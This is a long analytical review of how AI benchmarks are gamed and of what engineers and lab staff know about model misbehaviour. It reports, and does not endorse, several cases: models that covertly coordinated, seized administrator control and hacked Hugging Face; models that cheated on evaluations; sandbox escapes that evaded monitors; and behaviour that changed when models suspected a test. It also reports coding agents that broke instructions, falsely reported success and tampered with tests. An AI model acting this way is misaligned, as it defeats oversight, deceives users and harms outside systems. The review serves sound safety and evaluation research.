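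The explanation can also change during a single incident. Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models exploited one of its internal software systems for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI didn't notice until the system crashed in early July, so ignorance explains why it did nothing before then. The company then removed the models' access, patched the holes and chose to continue training, knowing what the models had done. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks. The engineers knew by then that their models looked for exploits, but had not predicted where the models would find the next one.

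## Do the people who build and use evaluations know how they are gamed?

People can correct a misleading score only if they can see what went wrong and have a reason to look. The evidence may be in the training data, the test code, the record of what a model did, or results that a company never published. Very few people can see all of these, and those who choose a model by its score usually see only the score.

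### Contamination and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of AI programming, had both problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem in the test is a real fault reported in an open-source Python project. The model gets the report and the code as it was before humans repaired the fault, and writes its own repair. Hidden tests from the original human repair then check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken.

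The original SWE-bench of 2023 had known defects, including tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. On 23 February 2026 the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 82:

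| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check for features missing from the description | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

In one faulty problem, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`. The human programmer chose that name, but the description doesn't include it, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

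Faults like this lower scores, but they also reward contamination, because a model that saw the human repair during training may remember the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. In its reasoning on one of them, the model drew on the project's release notes to identify a setting that the tests required but the description left out. A model that solved everything except the 82 faulty problems would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Most further gains would therefore have had to come from problems that a model could hardly solve without inside knowledge.

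OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark to look for contamination more widely. All three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the effect on each model's score is unknown.

Only a developer can search its own training data, but anyone who has the answers and access to a model can question it as OpenAI did. The faulty tests were even easier to inspect because the benchmark was public, yet they went unfixed for 18 months. Finding them took more than 800 expert reviews, and a company has little reason to pay for those while its scores are rising quickly. After progress had slowed, with the best score rising only six points in six months, OpenAI asked whether the benchmark was at fault.

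The audit was also better at finding tests that reject right answers than tests that accept wrong ones, because it looked at problems that models often fail. Tests that accept wrong answers make a problem easier to pass, so most of them would be among the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only sound tasks could score at most 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes, since human reviewers found that the main fault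 in 9.4% of the tasks was a test too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

### Choosing which results to publish

A company can also produce a misleading score from a sound benchmark. Suppose it trains fifty versions of a model, each with a 75% chance of solving any problem on a 500-problem test. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{500}} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}.$$

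The best of fifty scores will be about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so the company can report 79% for a model whose true average is 75%. The real gain would usually be smaller, because a model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never, so its scores vary less.

Companies can get a similar effect by reporting only the benchmarks on which their model does well. The published scores are accurate, but only the company's staff know about the others. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement that results were left out, but they can test the released model themselves.

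### Models that exploit the scorer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined transcripts of models' actions and any reasoning they wrote down during its cybersecurity evaluations. In these tests, a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters while following stated rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five models had cheated.

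UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat more often overall. When the institute asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. An evaluator who relies on a model's own account, or on its reasoning alone, will therefore miss many cases.

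The institute used another AI model to search the transcripts, and its staff manually review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes. They believe no model has cheated successfully in those results, but they can't count any cases they missed. This work takes time, and cheating can still spoil an evaluation. The institute notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

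In a much more serious example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The attack took place after OpenAI's internal system crashed in early July and before METR published its investigation on 26 August. Because Hugging Face hosts benchmarks, an agent that breaks in might reach the answers to its own tests, and someone who saw only its final score would have no way to know.

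Even people who have the transcripts can miss a case. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff found these in August while gathering records to share with METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

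Newer models may be making this work harder. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK institute's December findings, describes a test in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

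### Models that suspect a test

UK AISI has been studying evaluation awareness since at least April 2026, when *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined models' ability and tendency to distinguish tests from real use. In December it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

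凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether its suspicion changed its behaviour. It also comes from a single test, which may have looked unusually artificial.

A high rate of suspicion nevertheless makes good behaviour much harder to interpret. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test. If it would behave the same way in real use, its true rate of misbehaviour is very unlikely to be above 0.3%. But suppose that in 960 of the runs it wondered whether it was being tested, and that this was enough to make it behave. Only the other 40 runs would be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and 40 clean runs are compatible with a rate of misbehaviour as high as 7%. Even those 40 could be misleading, since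 a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

The 96% figure is more worrying if the model much less often suspects that it is being tested in real use. If it suspected this just as often there, and behaved well whenever it did, it would behave about as well in real use as in the evaluation.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to the effect on behaviour. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then rates whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Its main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is reasonable,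 because a model that suspects a test could become more careful or, if it decides that nothing is real, less careful.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Changing only one line isolates its effect well, though the line may also have worked as a hint to behave well. The author calls the research tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests.

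Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of the other environments on the same team's benchmark, but it exploited a flawed scoring rule in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. An evaluator who saw only the results from the traps would have thought the model far more honest than it was.

Specialists disagree about how much AI models' conduct has really improved. During a UK institute evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test. Either could explain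 their good results, but only better training would make them safer when they don't suspect a test.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

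Developers are in the best position to investigate evaluation awareness because they can examine a model's internal activity and compare tests with real use. They also know about the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Outside evaluators depend on the access a developer gives them. The UK institute did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave those models out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating.

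### What benchmark developers know

Large evaluation teams have specialists who study these problems, but many published benchmarks come from small groups of researchers. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2025 and January 2026.

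The participants knew a good deal about how benchmarks fail. Li and colleagues had planned to discuss how the meaning of "safe" changes over time, and had specifically set contamination aside. Participants raised it anyway, along with Goodhart's law and saturation, which is when all models score too well for a test to distinguish between them. This is stronger evidence of knowledge than a "yes" on a questionnaire, because nobody had prompted them with the terms. One participant thought a test question was valid only until its author showed it to someone.

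That participant regularly updated his benchmark and estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and did not plan to. They mostly blamed cost and a lack of incentives. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but never found out whether anyone was using it. Another needed new data that was hard to get. Their decisions are understandable, because the author of a free benchmark pays for its upkeep while other people get most of the benefit.

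Participants from industry judged the safety of their own companies' products from user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They did not use published benchmarks for this. One suspected that companies often publish safety benchmarks for publicity, and another worried that the benchmarks could give developers "a false sense" of safety.

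Li and colleagues do not report any participant discussing models that exploit the scorer or recognise a test. This may be because of the kind of benchmark the participants build. A model that answers a fixed set of mental health questions has far fewer opportunities to tamper with the scoring than an agent with access to a computer.

The sample is too small to show how common any of this is. One of the five participants updated a benchmark, which even in a random sample would be compatible with anything from under 1% to about 70% of developers doing so. The team also recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, not at random. The study is better evidence that people can understand contamination well and still leave a contaminated benchmark in use. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have wanted to appear competent, but that makes their admissions of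 neglect more believable.

### What product teams know

Downstream developers mostly read scores that other people produced. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work on products based on language models, including software for hospitals, lawyers and schools. The interviewees were researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketing staff, and most used models that other companies had trained.

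Twelve began with what they called "vibe checks", trying the system informally to see whether its answers seemed right. Seventeen collected user feedback, fifteen consulted experts and thirteen used some kind of automated test. Seven used public benchmarks or leaderboards to shortlist models. None ran large general benchmarks on their finished products, and one described such benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

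The participants mainly objected that public benchmarks measure the wrong things, which is a different problem from gaming. A model's score on school mathematics can be accurate and still be poor evidence of whether it will summarise a medical consultation correctly. A score on medical summaries might be highly relevant, but contamination could have inflated it. The planned interview topics did not include gaming, so we don't know how many participants understood it. But people who distrust a benchmark because it is irrelevant will be less easily misled by it, even if they don't know that models had seen the answers.

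The participants' own methods can be misleading too. One described user tests in which a model did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff saw a bug, but the user was delighted and thought the model had done exactly what they wanted. A thumbs-up from that user would have counted in the model's favour. Three participants used another language model as a judge, which can also miss faults.

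Seventeen of the 19 participants also had difficulty turning results into improvements, often because a poor score could come from the prompt, the model, the document search or some combination of them. One participant's team measured how well the customer's documents supported the product's answers. When this participant asked whether the company would withdraw the product if the scores were bad, nobody answered. Another described teams that released products with known problems because the results had arrived too late. Knowing more about gaming would not have helped these teams much.

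The sample came from professional networks, social media and conferences, so we can't infer from the counts how common each practice is in the industry. But some larger studies found similar habits. Van der Maden and colleagues cite research at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which teams spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing. The 19 interviews took place between February and May 2025, before most of the incidents described above, so product teams may have become more suspicious since.

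### Do warnings reach the people who choose models?

Scepticism about benchmarks seems fairly widespread. Li and colleagues cite an interview study by Hardy and colleagues, which found that people who use benchmarks at work generally know their limitations and often consider them an insufficient basis for decisions. Warnings about a particular benchmark may not reach these users, however. Benchmarks have no equivalent of the version numbers and notices that tell users when to stop using a software library, so people keep citing them long after they have become misleading. Benchmark builders often don't know who their users are, so they can't warn them directly.

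Even people who hear a warning about a benchmark may not know which one to use instead. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, but it later withdrew that recommendation.

How much this matters depends on how people use the scores. Suppose model A would score 70% and model B 72% without contamination, but contamination adds eight points to A's score and three to B's. A buyer who picks the model with the higher published score, 78% against 75%, gets the weaker one. A buyer who shortlists both and tries them on private tasks can still choose B. The seven product developers who consulted leaderboards used them to make a shortlist, which is a sensible way to use flawed scores.

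Private tests help much less with rare or hidden misconduct. A hospital software team can check whether a model summarises the hospital's records accurately, but a few weeks of trials are unlikely to reveal that the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. The team usually can't inspect the model's internal activity and may not see its full reasoning, so it has to rely on the developer and on bodies such as the UK institute to detect such behaviour. Their findings on evaluation awareness appear in long technical documents, and a buyer who reads only the headline safety score will miss them.

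## What do engineers who build products on AI models mean by "AI safety"?

Engineers who build products on AI models can leave some failures to the companies that train the models, but they have to decide which ones to check for themselves. What they mean by "AI safety" may indicate which failures they check for. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) asked these developers which failures they worry about and what they do about them.

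The team interviewed 18 people and discarded two interviews that produced no useful answers. It recruited 13 of the 18 by writing to 667 Hugging Face users, about 2% of whom took part. The other five were personal contacts. The team then surveyed 86 IT workers who had built AI software. Finally, it took 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near-harms from deployed AI, and sorted them by the kinds of failure the interviewees had named.

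### The failures they named

The interviewers began by asking participants broadly about their views on AI safety. One engineer thought of privacy and hallucination (a model confidently stating something false). Another named jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), stolen data, racist output, hallucination, and critical bugs in code copied from a model. A third had worked on preventing answers that were offensive or broke local laws.

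| Failure | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in the survey (out of 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Unreliable output, including hallucination | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Problems in fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
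| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Problems in pre-training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Unsafe data management | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |

The survey scores don't help much to rank these failures, because respondents rated all of them as very important. The interviews differ more from the incidents. Only five or six participants raised each kind of misuse, although each appears in more than a quarter of the incidents.

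Reward hacking, deceptive behaviour and evaluation gaming are missing from the list. The later stages of the study were unlikely to add them, because the survey questions and incident categories both came from the interviews. If an agent in the database had faked its test results, the researchers would probably have filed the case under unreliable output.

Fourteen of the 16 participants tested their models for failures, but some did so only lightly. One picked a few questions at random and read the answers, much like the "vibe checks" of other product teams. Only five looked into a model's background for possible risks, and eight relied on its supplier's reputation. One said that with Meta's models, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

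### Missing concepts or sensible priorities?

The engineers may have given these answers because they do not know the concepts of alignment research. Someone who has never thought about proxy rewards, for example, has little reason to mention a model that scores well without doing its task.

The interviews are weak evidence for this because when participants raised subjects such as superintelligence replacing humans, the interviewers steered them back to concrete technical failures. Some engineers had evidently come across a wider meaning of AI safety, but the study can't show how many. The steering doesn't fully explain the answers quoted above, though, because those came at the start of the interviews.

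The other explanation is that engineers sensibly concentrate on failures they can see and fix. A downstream developer can filter out an offensive answer, encrypt customer records or check a summary against its source, but can't change the reward that trained the model. The incidents partly support these priorities. Harmful output, which interviewees raised most often, accounts for a third of them, and unreliability accounts for half.

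However, focusing on visible failures leaves people exposed to unexpected ones. One participant admitted to dealing with "the problems that I see" rather than problems nobody had anticipated. The incidents also date from before mid-January 2025, when far fewer engineers worked with agents that run commands and report on their own work. Priorities that suit a customer service chatbot may be wrong for an agent that edits the tests it has to pass.

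Overall, the engineers' priorities look reasonable for the products they were building. This doesn't show that they understand reward hacking, because nobody asked them how a model could pass its tests without doing the task.

### What the security research found

Researchers have studied practitioners' awareness of security for longer. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems, such as poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. Like reward hacking, poisoning can produce a model that does well on ordinary tests.

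Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, summarise earlier work on attacks against machine learning systems. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations in 2020 and found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems. Boenisch and colleagues found in 2021 that awareness was low among 72 practitioners because they put functionality first. In 2022, Bieringer and colleagues found that people at small companies often confused attacks on the model with ordinary security problems. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people in 2023 for a paper titled with a participant's words, "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy", and identified lack of exposure to the attacks and related tools as a key obstacle.

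Kakkad and colleagues tried to find out what predicts concern by surveying 12 professionals. They conclude that a security background and an education in privacy predict it, while a background in machine learning does not. Their data don't support this. Here are the answers to a question about how relevant security is to machine learning:

| | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but not interdependent |
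|---|---|---|---|
| Has studied security | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Has not | 3 | 1 | 1 |

People who had studied security were *less* likely to call it extremely relevant. The difference isn't statistically significant either. Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used, asks how often chance alone would produce a table at least as unlikely as the observed one. There are 792 ways to choose which seven of the 12 people have studied security. Of these, 28 give the observed table, and another 29 give tables that are even less likely, so

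$$p = \frac{28 + 29}{792} \approx 0.07.$$

The researchers calculated only the probability of the observed table, 28/792, or 0.035, and treated it as the p-value. Correcting the same error raises the p-value for years of security experience from 0.017 to about 0.80. The published p-value for education in privacy, 0.001, also contains an arithmetic error, and the correct value is about 0.73. A survey of 12 people can't show what predicts concern, and lack of exposure remains the best-supported explanation for low awareness.

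Being concerned about security also doesn't make someone skilled at it. In a second study, Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 students two hacking exercises, with 15 minutes for each. The students had volunteered as security enthusiasts, and ten specialised in information security. Twelve solved an introductory exercise, but none managed to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it misclassified a cookie.

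Engineers who know little about security can also often ask a security team for help, just as one of Gao's participants left privacy questions to the legal and compliance teams. But another participant said, "you don't have any specialist for the AI safety". If nobody in a company is responsible for noticing that a model games its tests, the engineers who use it have to notice themselves.

### What coding agents do at work

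Many engineers now encounter these failures in their own tools. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents used AI agents daily at work in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what goes wrong when developers use coding agents. The researchers used a language model to search 20,574 logged sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done, and found 16,118. In 38% of these episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, for example by marking tasks as done without the approval the developer had asked for. In 23% it had misreported its own work, and in 18% it had written faulty code. An episode could belong to more than one category.

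In about nine in ten episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Episodes per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but violated instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than honest reporting because working code is easier to measure.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 agent reports from SWE-chat, a public set of coding sessions, with records of what the agents had done, whether or not anyone had objected to the reports. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. In one session from the wider study, an agent added calls to set up a database and said the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's routine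 had discarded every command because each one began with a comment.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by Transluce, found overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. This is much lower than the rate Yang and colleagues reported, because they counted any unsupported claim and Transluce counted only severe cases. A developer will therefore see small overstatements often and a serious one perhaps once in 50 or 60 sessions.

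Developers probably leave many of these claims unchallenged. Yang and colleagues sampled 500 sessions at random, checked at most one report from each and found an unfaithful claim in 162. At that rate, about 1,870 of the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues used would include such a claim. Yang and colleagues started their search for disputed claims from only 1,221 objections to inaccurate reports. Even if each objection came from a different session, about a third of the sessions with an unfaithful claim would contain no objection to one. This comparison is rough, and some developers will have noticed a false claim and fixed the code without objecting.

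Tampering with tests seems to be rarer than overstating success. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps of work by four coding agents. No agent told the test software to skip a test, and no agent's version of the tests passed when the originals failed, but the author confirmed 13 exaggerated claims of completion. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of the 14 agent configurations never took a planted shortcut while reporting the job as done. However, each had only 12 chances, so even a configuration that never did this could have a true rate of up to about 22%.

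### The collection of 3,607 complaints

The largest public collection of complaints is *Reward Hacking in the Wild*. *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* (2026), a blog post for users of OpenAI's coding agent, describes how the collection works. The complaints are posts from GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model sorts each post into one or more of 14 categories and rates its severity, but not every report is verified.

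| Category | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness (the agent does the task and also takes unauthorised actions) | 43.4% |
| Other misalignment | 43.1% |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Sycophancy | 9.1% |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% |
| Faked metrics | 2.4% |
| Tampering with tests | 1.2% |

The classifier labelled only 217 of the 3,607 posts "reward hacking", despite the collection's name. The name makes more sense if the term also covers agents that overstep their permissions to finish a task. An engineer who reads about "3,607 cases of reward hacking" could easily misunderstand what people are complaining about.

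These percentages are shares of complaints, so they can't show how often agents misbehave without a count of the sessions behind the posts, which nobody has. They also overrepresent failures that are easy to notice, which partly explains the low figure for test tampering. Suppose agents delete 100 important files and weaken 100 tests. If users notice 90 of the deletions but only five of the weakened tests, and post about a tenth of what they notice, the collection will contain about nine deletions and probably no more than one weakened test.

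### What developers call the problem

Surveys of developers mostly ask about trust and accuracy. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 46% of the 49,000 people in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. ADTmag (2026) reports that 87% were concerned about the accuracy of information from AI agents, and that 66% had encountered answers that were "almost right, but not quite". Our World in Data warns that respondents are not a random sample, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

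None of these figures measures how often developers notice deleted tests or false reports of success. The phrase "almost right, but not quite" describes an honest mistake as well as it describes a faked result. A developer who distrusts AI after many small errors would give the same answer about accuracy as one who has caught an agent faking a result.

The logged sessions are more informative about the words people use when something goes wrong. Developers in Yang's study told the agent that a fix was "still failing in CI" (the automated checks that run on each change), or asked it how six pending tasks had suddenly become 14. They recognised that a report was false without using any term from alignment research.

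They had less chance of recognising why a report was false. Tang and colleagues could not identify the cause from the log in 48% of the false reports they studied. An agent might falsely report that "all tests pass" because it misread an output, failed to run the tests or had learned that confident reports earn higher scores. The word "hallucination", which Gao's participants often used, does not distinguish between these causes.

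### Reward hacking as an ordinary bug

Engineers can do a lot about reward hacking without using the term. *Introducing Consort* (2026) describes agents that disable or delete tests so that the whole suite passes, and notes an existing proposal to treat tests as immutable. This rule works whether the agent is hacking or just confused. The post for Codex users also recommends blocking changes to test files and running other tests that the agent can't see.

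*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) builds the same idea into a benchmark. Agents see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests check the features in combination, as a real user would use them. If an agent passes far more of the visible tests than the hidden ones, it has probably written code to pass the tests rather than to meet the user's needs. An engineer can make this comparison without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

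Treating hacks as ordinary bugs also helps because engineers don't need a theory of the agent's motives. Many false reports are probably mistakes. In one of Yang's cases, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a summary line, then declared the code "All clean". The summary showed only that the check had run. An engineer who assumed deception might waste time looking for a motive when the solution was to read the full output.

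Unlike an ordinary bug, a hack often depends on how closely someone checks the work. Suppose an agent fails at 5% of its tasks, whether or not they have good tests. An engineer who inspects 100 well-tested tasks will find about five failures and can expect a similar rate elsewhere. Now suppose the agent has learned to satisfy whatever checks it meets, and fails at 1% of well-tested tasks but 20% of poorly tested ones. The same inspection finds about one failure, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the agent is also very reliable on poorly tested tasks.

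Programmers usually confirm a fix by running the tests, but passing tests are poor evidence that a hack is fixed if the agent has learned to pass them without writing correct code. Blocking one hack may also lead the agent to another, as when Qwen's agents found new commands after engineers blocked the old ones. Rogero adds that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while mentioning it in their reasoning. He also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. A written instruction such as "never modify the tests" is therefore weaker protection than a permission setting that stops the agent from modifying them.

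Tests of the finished product can also miss an agent's misconduct during the work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) describes agents that overstepped the limits of their tasks while appearing to complete them. An engineer who thinks only of bugs may check whether the program works and never look at what else the agent changed.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that knowing how reports typically go wrong helps people find unfaithful claims, although it tested AI systems rather than people. When the researchers simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. A detector built from the same model and guided by their list of how reports go wrong caught 87%, with fewer false alarms. The detector also followed a more structured procedure, so the list may not account for all of the improvement. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on engineers, but it would be easy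 to do. Researchers could give half the engineers a page on how agents game tests and overstate success, then compare how many false claims each half finds in the same reports.

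## What do frontier-lab staff know and believe that others do not?

Frontier-lab staff should be the best-informed practitioners, because they can inspect the reward, compare versions of a model from different stages of training, and use new models before anyone else. When a coding agent overstates its work, they can often find the cause, which engineers outside the lab usually have to guess. But there is little direct evidence of what lab staff understand, and most of it comes from one small interview study and from statements that staff chose to make in public.

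### What staff can see

Training records are especially useful for explaining reward hacking. OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, which anyone could notice, but only staff could trace the habit to a reward model. Staff also see failures in models that the public cannot use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, ran on models that OpenAI was still testing internally.

Frontier-lab staff also have more experience of evaluation awareness. Jacob Coxon, who researched model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models knowing they are being tested is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Outsiders mostly have to rely on published figures from a few tests.

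But records are useful only if somebody reads them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code anymore, and an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

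Bodkin and colleagues chose these quotations to argue for compulsory checks of understanding, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. But they are consistent with randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which the paper also cites. In those experiments, AI help impaired developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging as they learned a new programming library. A lab researcher who relies on an agent's summary of its own work is in much the same position as the product engineers who received false reports.

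### Interviews at labs and universities

The closest thing to a direct comparison of lab staff with academics covers a broader subject than reward hacking. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about AI systems that do AI research, including whether they expected an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. This is relevant to reward hacking because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, flaws in AI-written research code can carry over into the next model, and companies may have to retrain the model to remove them.

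The team invited 182 people, and about 14% agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

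Field and colleagues tried to recruit people who disagreed, for example by asking participants to recommend others with different views. But many participants had already published on self-improving AI or thought hard about it. The sample therefore helps explain why informed people disagree, but it is a poor guide to how many researchers hold each view.

Seventeen participants expected AI to progress from helping with code to working autonomously and eventually making discoveries. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. Participants in both groups often expected choosing good ideas to be harder to automate than carrying out research.

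Twenty participants gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers. These results don't match the abstract, according to which 17 of the 25 participants expected such models to be increasingly reserved for internal use. If companies keep their best models to themselves, outsiders will find it even harder to learn what lab staff know.

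### Twenty, eighteen or fourteen?

Three different numbers describe how many participants were worried about automated AI research:

| Number | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 25 | Abstract by Field and colleagues | People who named it among the most severe and urgent AI risks |
| 18 of 25 | Results section by Field and colleagues | Interviews in which someone described it as amplifying other AI risks |
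| 14 of 25 | Bodkin and colleagues | People whom a chart in the interview study places at "serious" or "primary" risk |

The figure of 20 appears only in the abstract, without a breakdown. The other two figures differ partly because they measure different things. Someone who thinks automation speeds up every other threat would count towards the 18, even if they consider those threats small. The methods also differed, since Field identified the themes in the interviews alone, whereas Claude sorted the participants into the categories on the charts and could answer "unsure".

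The safest reading is that more than half of the participants considered automated research a serious risk. Whether the true count is 14 or 20 matters less than it seems, because the team recruited people partly for their interest in the subject.

### The divide between labs and universities

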